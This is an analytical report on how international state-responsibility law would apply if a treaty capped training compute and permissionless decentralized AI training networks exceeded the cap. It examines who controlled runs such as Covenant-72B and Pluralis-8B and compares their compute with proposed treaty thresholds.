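# State responsibility for permissionless decentralized AI training networks

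## Open training networks, compute limits and the idea of state responsibility

Permissionless decentralized AI training uses computers owned by many independent people and companies to train one AI model. The computers are often in different countries and work together over the internet. Anyone whose hardware meets the technical requirements can join, and some networks pay participants in blockchain tokens.

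State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a country has committed a wrongful act and what the legal consequences are. It would become relevant to open training networks if governments agreed to cap the computing power used to train a single AI model. Such an agreement would bind states, but the participants in an open network are private parties in many countries, and there may be no company in charge that any one government could order to stop.

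### How one model trains in many places

A large language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Inside a data center, thousands of chips make the adjustments together and exchange results several times a second. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for that, so open networks exchange results rarely and in compressed form.

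Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the procedure for a permissionless run that produced a model of 72 billion parameters. A participant's computer or group of computers is a node, and one round of training goes like this:

1. Every node starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own portion of the data, without contacting the others. In this run that meant 30 training steps, or about 20 minutes.
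3. The node works out how far its parameters have moved. It keeps only the largest changes and rounds them heavily, which makes the message more than 146 times smaller. It saves the remainder for later rounds.
4. The node uploads this compressed update to online storage. A validator, which is a participant that scores the nodes' contributions, selects the updates that will count.
5. Every node downloads the selected updates, averages them and applies the average to the copy it started with. All nodes now hold the same new model, and the next round begins.

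Let θ be the shared model at the start of a round and θ_r the version that node r reaches after training alone. Ignoring compression, the node's update is Δ_r = θ − θ_r. With R selected nodes, the new shared model is θ − α × (Δ_1 + … + Δ_R)/R, where α sets the size of the step. α was 1 for most of the run, which makes the new shared model the plain average of the local models. The exchange took about 70 seconds per round, so the chips were training roughly 94.5 percent of the time.

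Two features of this procedure matter for the law. It averages the work of all the nodes, so nobody can later identify which part of the model came from one country. Every node also holds a full copy of the model, so the others can carry on if one government shuts down the nodes on its territory.

Not every network has the second feature. *Agora* (2026), from the startup Pluralis Research, reports a permissionless run in which each of 330 nodes held only one stage of the model and no single party had all of it. With that design, a state could host part of a run without having a complete model in its territory.

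### Decentralized, distributed and permissionless

Writers on AI policy often use "decentralized" and "distributed" interchangeably. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, for instance, uses "decentralized" for a company that spreads one run over several data centers. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, proposed calling training "distributed" when a central entity coordinates it across physically distant pools of compute, and "decentralized" when a community provides the compute and no central entity coordinates the work.

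It is fairly easy to find someone to hold accountable for a distributed training run. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centers with enough compute for frontier models, even counting several sites together. An inspector trying to identify who was behind such a run could start with a short list of companies, each of which has a home state.

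Hardly anything fully meets the definition of decentralized training. Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized, and their conference slides listed the absence of a coordinator as still "to be achieved". They explain that a network can still have a center if one server merges all the updates, or if an organization assigns the work, monitors the nodes and manages resources. A network without such a server could therefore still have a coordinating organization.

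It is safer to define decentralized training by ownership, so the term here means training one model on internet-connected computers owned by many independent parties. Whether someone still controls the training run is a separate question of fact, and much of the legal argument depends on it.

A training run is "permissionless" if anyone can join without the organizers' approval. A decentralized run can instead have a whitelist, with the organizers approving each contributor. A permissionless run can still set demanding requirements. Lidin and colleagues expected every node to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which are expensive data-center hardware, and the validator rejected poor or suspicious work. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates at each step and 16.9 had theirs accepted. These checks cover hardware and results, but none requires participants to give a legal name or country,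 the two facts a government would most want.

### Measuring a run and limiting it

The usual unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. It counts the total arithmetic in a run. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS, for operations per second, measures the speed of a machine.) A common estimate for the total is

C = 6ND

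where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4. For a model of 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12), or about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

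The formula is a rule of thumb, and in an open network it leaves out the rejected nodes' work if D covers only the text used to produce accepted updates. On the averages above, the whole network could have done about 40 percent more arithmetic than 6ND gives, assuming a rejected node did as much work as an accepted one. An agreement that capped "the compute of a run" would have to specify whether the cap included the rejected nodes' work.

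A compute limit is an agreed ceiling, usually in FLOP, above which a training run is banned or needs a license or monitoring. Compute is used because it is a rough proxy for what a model can do. An early draft co-written by Andrea Miotti, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban the development of AI systems above a set level of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) also sets limits in FLOP and would verify them by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them.

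No international compute limit appears to be in force as of December 2026. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and recent diplomacy supports this view. In September President Trump rejected a slowdown of frontier development, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, and the executive who had proposed one admitted that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be out of reach. The two countries have since reached two narrower agreements, neither of which limits training. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and to keep humans in charge of major military decisions, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

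Work at the United Nations is at an even earlier stage. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on November 23 the Secretary-General asked states to develop such a framework within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists his suggested starting points as safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

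One treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention (2026), which the European Union ratified on May 15. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no compute limit. Any breach of a compute limit is therefore hypothetical for now, and the wording of such a limit has not yet been settled.

### When a state is responsible

The standard statement of the law is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), or Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts. States have never made the articles a treaty, but lawyers generally regard most of them as customary law, which binds states because they follow it and accept it as law.

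Article 2 sets two conditions for a wrongful act: an action or failure to act must be attributable to the state under international law, and it must breach an international obligation of that state. The Articles add no general requirement of bad intent or of damage to another country; whether either matters depends on the obligation. For example, if a treaty obliges its parties to enact a certain law, a party that fails to enact it is in breach even if nobody has been harmed.

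The obligations themselves come from the treaty in question, not from the Articles, so the text of a compute agreement would determine what counts as a breach.

Attribution is the legal step that treats the conduct of a person or group as the conduct of a state. A state acts through its organs, such as ministries, courts and police, and through people who act under the direction, instigation or control of those organs. International law does not attribute private conduct, as such, to a state, even when the person or company is linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. According to the International Law Commission, this is partly to confine responsibility to the state as an organization and partly because private persons act on their own account. Under this rule, a company that lends its chips to an open training run is not acting for its government. There are exceptions, and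 courts have spent decades working out when they apply.

A government can still be responsible for its own failure to act. The commentary gives the example of a private crowd that seizes an embassy. The seizure is not the host government's act, but the government is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. This looks like the more promising route for an open training run, because the question becomes what the government had a duty to do about the participants, and no one has to show that they worked for a state.

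How strict that duty is depends on its type. A duty of result requires the state to bring about a stated outcome. A duty of effort, which lawyers call an obligation of conduct and often describe as due diligence, requires the state to take reasonable measures toward an outcome but not to guarantee it. In a 1988 case about protests in Austria, the European Court of Human Rights held that states must take reasonable measures to let lawful demonstrations proceed peacefully but cannot guarantee that they will. According to the Commission's commentary, tribunals usually read duties to prevent an event as duties of effort.

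The line between a duty to achieve a result and a duty to make reasonable efforts is less sharp in practice. In *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), an Italian court had convicted a man who never received actual notice of his trial. The European Court treated the right to a fair hearing as a duty of result, yet it still examined what more Italy could have done, and the International Law Commission concluded that the outcome had not depended on this classification. The choice would still matter for a compute limit. If a skilled operator hid some nodes from competent inspectors, a state that had guaranteed there would be no such nodes would be in breach, while one that had promised reasonable efforts probably would not be.

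### One run, six states

In a hypothetical case, an international agreement limits every training run to 10^24 FLOP. An open run then uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what the 6ND rule estimates for training a model with 150 billion parameters on 2.2 trillion tokens. The run's nodes are in five countries, and the run operator (the company that designed and launched the run) is incorporated in a sixth. All six states are parties to the agreement.

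| State | Part in the run | Share of compute | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hosts nodes | 30% | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| B | Hosts nodes | 25% | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| C | Hosts nodes | 20% | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| D | Hosts nodes | 15% | 0.3 × 10^24 |
| E | Hosts nodes | 10% | 0.2 × 10^24 |
| F | Run operator incorporated here; no nodes | 0% | 0 |

The run used twice the permitted compute, but no host state supplied more than 60 percent of the permitted amount. An inspector who counted every operation on state A's territory would find nothing above the limit, and an inspector in state F would find no training.

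International law does not automatically add the shares together. Article 15 recognizes a breach made up of many acts that are wrongful only when taken together, but it concerns a series of acts by one state. The same conduct can be attributable to several states at once, but even then the basic principle is that each state is responsible for its own conduct under its own obligations.

Responsibility therefore depends largely on what the six states promised. If each promised only that its own government would not train above the limit, none appears to be in breach, because no government has trained anything. If they capped the compute that a run may use within each party's territory, all five hosts are below the cap. If they guaranteed that nobody on their territory would contribute to an oversized run, A to E all appear responsible, including E with its tenth, but F does not unless the guarantee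 also covers companies. If they promised reasonable efforts, the answer could differ from state to state, since it depends on what each government knew and could have stopped.

Who, if anyone, has broken the agreement?

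## What the technical records of real runs show about who controls them

Before deciding which of the six states broke the agreement, we need to know whether anyone directed the run. That is a question of fact, and the people who ran open training networks have published enough engineering detail to answer most of it. A common view is that such systems have no director. Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Sovereign Agents* that when AI agents run on blockchains and similar infrastructure, responsibility spreads across designers, infrastructure providers, protocol governance and economic participants, which undermines ordinary oversight. Their paper is about software agents, not training, but open training networks advertise themselves in much the same terms.

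In every run, some person or program must write the software, choose the data, admit nodes, score their updates, merge the updates, store files and, in some networks, pay participants. Each of these jobs is a control point if whoever does it can stop or change the run. Two open runs, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, have detailed public records. INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, which accepted only approved participants, are useful comparisons.

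### Covenant-72B

The company Covenant AI designed and launched Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-parameter run described earlier, and published a report on it in March 2026. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in TAO tokens for AI work. Bittensor consists of subnets, which are separate markets, and each subnet's creator writes its task and scoring rules. Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3, one of three that Covenant AI operated.

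At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues counted Bittensor identities, which can change hands, so the true number may be higher. On average, about 24 participants were active at any one time, but the team capped contributors at 20 per round. The surplus was deliberate, so that a replacement was ready whenever a node dropped out.

Clark writes in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, that the run had about 20 participants with eight B200 chips each, or 160 chips in all. An investigator could investigate that many participants one by one. Each needed a data-center server, so it probably had a landlord or cloud provider with billing records.

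### How Gauntlet scores a node

Covenant-72B had no list of approved participants, so it needed another way to keep out useless or hostile work. That was Gauntlet, a scoring system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had tried on a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds. A validator does the scoring as follows:

1. Each node uploads its update during a short window at the end of the round. The blockchain supplies the clock, and the validator ignores anything early or late.
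2. The validator runs quick checks on many nodes. It looks at the format of the update and compares a few of the node's parameters with its own, to estimate how many steps the two copies of the model have drifted apart. A gap of more than about three steps counts as a failure. Each failure cuts part of the node's score by a quarter.
3. For a small random sample of nodes (five per round in the 2025 run), the validator tests whether the update helps. It applies the update to its own copy of the model and measures the change in prediction error.
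4. It repeats this test on text that it had assigned to that node alone. A node that did its own work should improve the model more on its assigned text than on random text. A node that copied someone else's update should show no such difference.
5. Results vary a lot between rounds, so the validator ranks the sampled nodes against each other and keeps a long-run rating for each, much as a multiplayer game rates its players.
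6. The node's final score is its rating multiplied by its record on the assigned-text test. The best-scoring nodes enter the average with equal weight, and the rest count for nothing. There were 15 places in the 2025 run and at most 20 in Covenant-72B.

The test in step 3 is

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where L is the prediction error, θ the shared model, Δ the node's update, D a random sample of training text and β a small step size. A positive score means that the update made the model better.

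Payment depends on the final scores but is not proportional to them. The validator subtracts the lowest score from every score and squares the result. If the lowest score is 1, a node that scores 5 earns four times as much as one that scores 3, because 4 squared is four times 2 squared. Squaring encourages someone with ten GPUs to run one strong node rather than ten weak ones.

As a safeguard, Covenant-72B's software rescaled each update relative to the median update size, so that one participant could not dominate the average with a very large update.

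### Who could steer Covenant-72B

Gauntlet leaves a great deal of power with the validator. Owners run nodes on their own machines and may alter the software, but a node that averages a different set of updates drifts away from the validator's copy of the model, fails the quick checks and loses income. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged this in the 2025 paper, writing that the arrangement lets the system "easily propagate various control mechanisms".

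On Bittensor, several validators can score the same nodes. The blockchain combines their scores, giving more weight to validators with more stake, meaning tokens put at risk as a guarantee of good behavior. In the 2025 run, however, only the validator with the most stake supplied the list of selected nodes and told newcomers where to find a saved copy of the model. The developers did this for simplicity and expected that later versions could spread both jobs among several validators. The Covenant-72B report still describes a single validator that selects contributors and broadcasts its choice.

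Anyone with enough stake could in principle take that position, so the distribution of stake matters. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured it across all 64 subnets then active. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets could together form a majority. Lui and Sun both work at FLock.io, another company in decentralized AI, and their data stop in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. The figures cannot show who controlled Subnet 3 a year later, but they make it unsafe to assume that a system with many wallets has many decision-makers.

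Storage was a second concentration point. The nodes exchanged their updates through R2, the storage service of the American company Cloudflare. Each participant opened an account there and published the credentials that let others read its files. This gave reliable timestamps and spared participants from configuring firewalls, but it also meant that all communication passed through Cloudflare, as the 2025 paper concedes. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, the run would have stopped, though probably only until participants moved to another provider, because the software works with any storage that uses the same widely adopted interface.

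The clearest evidence that the team directed the run is the changes it made during training. The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the model, and a schedule normally lowers it over time. Around step 80,000, when fewer nodes were taking part than the schedule assumed, the team held the rate flat for 13,500 steps (450 rounds, or six to seven days at the usual pace). Around step 110,000, progress began to stall, and the team cut α, the size of the step every node takes after averaging, from 1 to 0.65. Each node applies α itself, so a node that kept the old value would have ended up with a different model from the validator's.

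Covenant AI also switched the data near the end, using a mixture of instructions, synthetic web text, code, mathematics and repeated web text for the last 14.2 billion tokens. The company then trained the chat version outside the network. Someone watched the error curve, diagnosed a problem and changed a setting for everyone, which is direction in the ordinary sense, whether or not a court would consider it direction in law.

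### The dispute over who controls Bittensor

Covenant AI did not control the blockchain its run relied on. On April 9, 2026, within weeks of the report, its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. Dare wrote that the network's promise that no single entity controls it "is a lie". According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), three people jointly hold the keys that authorize network upgrades. Dare alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three and deployed changes on his own.

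Dare also accused Steeves of punishing the company by suspending emissions (the newly created tokens that pay a subnet's participants), removing its moderation rights, deprecating its infrastructure and selling tokens to pressure it. The two men had co-authored the 2025 Gauntlet paper, Steeves as a member of the Opentensor Foundation.

Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he could not suspend emissions and had no privileges beyond those of a normal token holder. He had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's subnets because, he said, they were not running and their code was destroying nearly all of their payouts. On Bittensor, such sales by any holder change a subnet's emissions. He said the sales were less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted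 that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controls the three-person group.

The crypto news outlet Unchained reported that on the day of Dare's announcement, a new website called Tao Papers published material from whistleblowers who claimed that 38 of 41 network upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure controlled by Steeves. The other two signatories allegedly co-signed within minutes. Outsiders should be able to check the signatures because they are on a public blockchain. Steeves's control of the infrastructure is harder to verify, and that part of the claim depends on the whistleblowers.

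Both sides had money at stake, and the main allegation remains unproven. But in both accounts, a known individual could affect what participants earned. In Dare's version, one man could cut off a team's income through his control of the network, while in Steeves's, a large investor could reduce it by selling tokens.

That is weaker than control over training. According to Steeves, the subnets were idle at the time, so nobody halted a live run. Lower pay also does not shut down GPUs, so participants with another reason to train could have continued.

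### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis Research kept much tighter control of its open run. From May 14 to June 23, 2026, it trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on a system called Agora. Text passed through the model's seven stages in order and corrections came back in reverse, so all seven had to work for training to continue. The 330 outside nodes belonged to 176 operators, many of whom Pluralis did not know personally. Nodes came and went throughout the run, with 669 joins and 607 departures, including repeats by the same machine.

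A program called the Authorizer controlled entry. It could check a new node's memory, connection speed and delay, and whether other nodes could reach it. It also checked that the node was running an unmodified copy of the software. Every node had to log in, so that Pluralis could bar one that misbehaved. The Authorizer then assigned the node to whichever stage most needed it. The run was permissionless in the sense that this process was automatic and no staff member picked participants.

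Pluralis still set the rules for joining. It admitted only consumer graphics cards and one comparable data-center model, partly to test the system under difficult conditions, and it allowed 60 contributors at a time. Over the run, the Authorizer received 3,334,054 requests from 612 internet addresses and refused 99.98 percent of the requests. Most refusals went to machines that kept retrying while the run was full. The Authorizer admitted 208 of the addresses at least once and never admitted the other 404.

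The Authorizer gave each node a digitally signed credential that tied its identity to a cryptographic key and carried an expiry date. Nodes checked each other's credentials directly, so the Authorizer took no part in the exchange of training data. Pluralis could expel a node by declining to renew its credential. A second program, the Health Monitor, compared the nodes present with the admission records and kept a history of which nodes had been present, the kind of record a registration duty would need.

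Pluralis also did part of the computing and all of the merging:

- For the first 5,000 of about 60,000 steps, every node belonged to Pluralis.
- After that, the first and last stages still ran only on Pluralis machines, 8 and 16 of them. These two stages supplied about 30 percent of the pooled computing capacity during the run's most productive stretch.
- Each of the five middle stages had four Pluralis machines alongside the contributors' nodes. That makes 44 Pluralis machines in all, next to about 61 from outside.
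- Only Pluralis machines averaged the parameters. Contributors sent theirs in and received the result.
- New contributors downloaded their starting copy from cloud storage, which Pluralis nodes refreshed every 500 steps.

Pluralis's machines together covered all seven stages, so the company appears to have had the whole model. A state with jurisdiction over Pluralis could therefore have gained access to all of it. *Agora* says that no single party had the whole model, which was true of the contributors but apparently not of the company.

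The same report describes Agora as a system in which no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster, but the team says this run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". If Pluralis had switched off its machines, training would have stopped at once, whatever the contributors wanted, because those machines ran the first stage, which reads the text, and the last stage, which computes the error.

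Pluralis had much less power over the contributors' machines. It had no privileged access to them and saw only the data that the nodes reported or published to one another. It could exclude a machine from the run but could not seize it, inspect it or stop its owner from using it for something else. Only the owner, or the state where the machine is located, could do that.

### Runs with approved participants

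The startup Prime Intellect organized INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter run on 1 trillion tokens with up to 14 nodes and 112 H100 chips, and used a whitelist to control who could take part. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) credits 26 providers of computing power "from locations all around the world". A few are recognizable organizations, such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI, but most are listed by screen name, so the public record does not show which legal persons they are. Prime Intellect may know more about them than it published. But approving participants is not the same as identifying them, and a treaty that required only approval might not reveal who any of them are.

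Nous Research's Psyche network coordinates training through a smart contract, a program that the Solana blockchain executes automatically. The contract does much of what Pluralis did with its own servers. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, it keeps the list of participants and moves the run from one phase to the next. It also supplies the random numbers used to assign data to nodes and choose which nodes witness the others' work. The contract removes a node if enough others report that it has gone silent, and it pauses training if too few nodes remain.

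People made the larger decisions. For its first run, Consilience, Nous Research chose a 40-billion-parameter design and planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens. It picked broad web text and code over data aimed at benchmark scores because it wanted a model representative of humanity's creative output. Nous also decided who could take part. Its *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* stated that the test network would begin with whitelisted compute.

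The whitelist also had a technical purpose. Different chips give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so a node that repeats another's work to check it may not get an exact match. Nous had a theory of how to check results within a tolerance but called practical verification an open problem. Until someone solves it, the whitelist guards against bad contributions, as Gauntlet does on Subnet 3.

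Nous Research later moved on to other models. The Consilience checkpoint that Covenant AI used for comparison had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6 percent of the original plan. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous declared the first run a successful test and announced several new ones, which it wrote are coordinated by smart contracts "with no human intermediary". That may be true of the round-by-round coordination, but the same announcement shows that the company decided which models to train next.

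### Who did each job

| Job | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the code | Covenant AI, with academic and Bittensor co-authors on Gauntlet | Pluralis | Prime Intellect | Nous Research |
| Chose the data | Covenant AI | Pluralis | Prime Intellect | Nous Research |
| Admitted nodes | Open registration on Bittensor | Pluralis, through the Authorizer | Organizer's whitelist | Nous Research's whitelist |
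| Scored or checked work | Validator running Gauntlet | Pluralis's admission and health checks; nodes' own self-checks | Organizer vetted participants beforehand | Randomly chosen nodes acted as witnesses |
| Merged updates | Every node, from the validator's list | Pluralis machines only | Nodes, jointly | Every node |
| Hosted storage | Cloudflare, in participants' accounts | Cloud storage that Pluralis filled | Hugging Face, for published checkpoints | Hugging Face or other nodes |
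| Paid participants | Bittensor, in tokens, according to scores | No payment reported | Participants donated compute | No payment reported |
| Could stop or change the run | Covenant AI changed settings; the validator chose contributors; Cloudflare could interrupt | Pluralis could do both at once | Prime Intellect, as organizer | Nous Research chose the runs; the contract could pause them |

A known organization wrote the software and chose the data in all four runs, so none of them supports the idea that nobody was in charge. The runs differ in how much would have survived if that organization had quit or obeyed an order to stop.

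Pluralis-8B could not have survived, but Covenant-72B might have, because every node held the full model and another validator could have taken over the list. Events after Covenant AI left give this view some support. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, describes plans on Subnet 3, later in April, for a model about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B. A plan is weaker evidence than a trained model, but the subnet had evidently continued without the company that made it famous.

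### Where the operators and nodes are

A government needs to identify the organization that directed a run and connect it to a state, but the technical records contain little evidence of that connection. The title pages of the Covenant-72B and Agora reports give trade names, Covenant AI and Pluralis Research, with no country of incorporation. Mila, a partner named on the Covenant-72B report, is easier to place because it is a research institute in Montreal. The Consilience checkpoint was released under the name of the Psyche Foundation, so Nous Research may not be the only legal person involved. Company registers, contracts and tax records could probably show which legal entities took part and where they are based.

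Data on the nodes' locations exist but are scattered. Pluralis published a dashboard showing the geographic distribution of its nodes, and it logged the internet addresses of everyone who asked to join. Its admission rules also limited distance by capping the round-trip delay to a node at 80 milliseconds. Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so no contributor could have been more than about 8,000 kilometers from the point Pluralis measured from. Half were within about 2,800 kilometers. These distances rule out parts of the world but don't show which countries the nodes were in.

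Who can see the nodes' locations depends on the network's design. Agora's nodes needed public addresses because they exchanged data directly. In Psyche, about 90 percent of connections are direct, so participants can usually see each other's addresses. Covenant-72B's nodes did not need to connect to one another, so Cloudflare was better placed than any participant to know where the uploads came from. Even a visible address can belong to a relay or a rented server, and it does not reveal the operator's legal name.

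### Which controls the designers intend to remove

None of the four runs is still going in its original form, so the operators' plans matter more than the old settings. Pluralis wants a protocol that can run without central orchestration. It has already shrunk the first stage of the model by about half, which could let contributors host it. The developers of Gauntlet expect to spread the validator's remaining special jobs among several validators. Nous describes its approved test network as a step toward a fully decentralized one. If all of this works, an order to the operator could no longer stop a run already under way.

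There are practical reasons to doubt that operators will give up central control quickly. Pluralis let only its own machines do the merging because a contributor that left halfway through would leave part of the model unaveraged for everyone. After outsiders joined, lookups in the shared directory that nodes use to find each other took nine to ten times as long. The last stage of the model is also the heaviest. Central control made the run faster and more reliable, so an operator trying to train a competitive model has good reason to keep it.

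Prime Intellect has moved toward more central control. Its later work, including *INTELLECT-2* (2025) and *INTELLECT-3* (2025), is on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks and learning from the results. In *INTELLECT-2*, untrusted machines around the world generated the practice attempts, but only trusted central machines updated the model. If open networks follow this path, nodes in many countries could do much of the computing while one operator makes every change to the model.

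Covenant AI left Bittensor and said it would continue decentralized training elsewhere. After its departure, Bittensor co-founder Steeves predicted "headless" subnets and proposed a new form of ownership based on how long a team commits to locking up its tokens. Investors who lost confidence in a team could shift their support to "another team, or agent" to manage the subnet. Someone would still choose the data and settings under this proposal, but whoever did so could change during a run, and the state with any authority over them could change too.

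## How large these runs are compared with proposed limits

A compute agreement would apply only to training runs above a certain size, even if it is clear who directed a smaller run. The open runs described so far all fell below the thresholds for a ban in the main draft agreements. But they exceeded the lowest threshold for monitoring, and Covenant-72B used almost half the compute that would trigger the strictest ban.

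### The limits in draft agreements

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four give figures for the compute limit: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025), and *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025).

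| Proposal | License or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 (monitoring) | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of a finished model | Monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 | None given |
| Aguirre | 10^25 (license) | 10^27 | License above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 (license) | 10^27 | License above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |

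The highest proposed limit on training compute is 1,000 times the lowest. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute each year. Their limit would have ruled out many existing models. By their count, 50 to 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. They describe all their numbers as guesses that need further study.

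The draft agreement's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP matters for open networks, which usually publish their models. The draft treats any training of a model that existed before the agreement as "post-training", even if it only continues the original training. A network that resumed work on Covenant-72B could therefore use only 10^23 FLOP. By the 6ND rule, that is enough for about 230 billion tokens, roughly a fifth of the original run's total.

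### What the runs add up to

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48% |
| Psyche Consilience (published checkpoint) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 29% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 6% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3% |

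The first three totals come from the 6ND rule, and Pluralis measured the fourth. All four runs are above the 10^22 threshold for monitoring and below the 10^24 threshold for a ban. Counting the rejected nodes' work could bring Covenant-72B to about 6.9 × 10^23, which is still below the ban threshold.

None of these totals would be large enough to need a license under the other three proposals. A ban at 10^25 FLOP would allow a run up to 21 times as large as Covenant-72B, and a ban at 10^27 FLOP would allow one up to about 2,100 times as large.

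The next large run could change this. The trillion-parameter model that Subnet 3 planned in April 2026 would need about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP if it trained on as much text as Covenant-72B and used all its parameters for every token. That is more than six times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues and still below the other three bans. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would reduce the total.)

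### Which figure should count

For Pluralis-8B, the 6ND rule gives 6 × (8.6 × 10^9) × (500 × 10^9), or about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Pluralis measured 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, 19 percent more. *Agora* does not break down the measured total, but it describes two kinds of work that the rule leaves out.

The 6ND rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, because it counts only calculations that use parameters. By a ratio given in *Agora*, these comparisons add about 7 percent to the 6ND total for a model of this width reading 4,096 tokens at a time. That share would roughly double if the software also calculated comparisons that the model does not use.

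The second is repeated work. To save memory, each node discarded its intermediate results after passing a piece of text to the next stage, so it had to redo the forward calculation before it could use the correction that came back. This raises the computation required from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8, or about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP for the whole run. Since that is more than Pluralis measured, the measured total can't include all the repeated work.

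A treaty inspector could also defend an estimate based on the model's uncompressed size. Pluralis compressed parts of the model to send less data over the internet, and the uncompressed equivalent would have about 12 billion parameters. Using that number in the 6ND rule gives 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The choice of counting method makes no difference for Pluralis-8B, because every figure falls between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would matter for a run planned close to the limit. A run that is legal at 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule would be illegal if repeated work counted, because its total would reach 1.2 × 10^24.

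The draft by Scher and colleagues defines FLOP by "the number of mathematical operations done", which suggests that repeated work counts, since the chips perform it. The draft also gives no discount for calculations in low-precision number formats. However, it does not mention repeated work or rejected updates, and a treaty should specify whether each counts.

An inspector can calculate 6ND from the size of the model and the amount of training text, even before the run starts, but the result leaves out some of the computation actually done. A measured total is more complete, but in an open network it depends on reports from machines that the operator doesn't own.

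### How fast an open network trains

The faster a network trains, the less time governments would have to find and stop an illegal run. Two estimates of the speed of Templar, Covenant AI's network, differ by a factor of about ten.

The lower one follows from the settings that Lidin and colleagues published:

1. At each step, a node processed 192 pieces of text of 2,048 tokens each. Over the 30 steps of a round, that makes about 11.8 million tokens.
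2. With 20 nodes contributing, the network processed about 236 million tokens per round.
3. At 6 FLOP per parameter and token, a round took about 1.02 × 10^20 FLOP.
4. A round lasted 20 minutes plus 70 seconds for the exchange, or 1,270 seconds. The speed was therefore about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

The higher figure comes from *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The analysis puts Templar's "effective throughput" at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second but does not show the calculation.

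| Estimate | FLOP per second | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| From the settings of Lidin and colleagues | 8 × 10^16 | 145 days |
| Epoch AI | 9 × 10^17 | 13 days |

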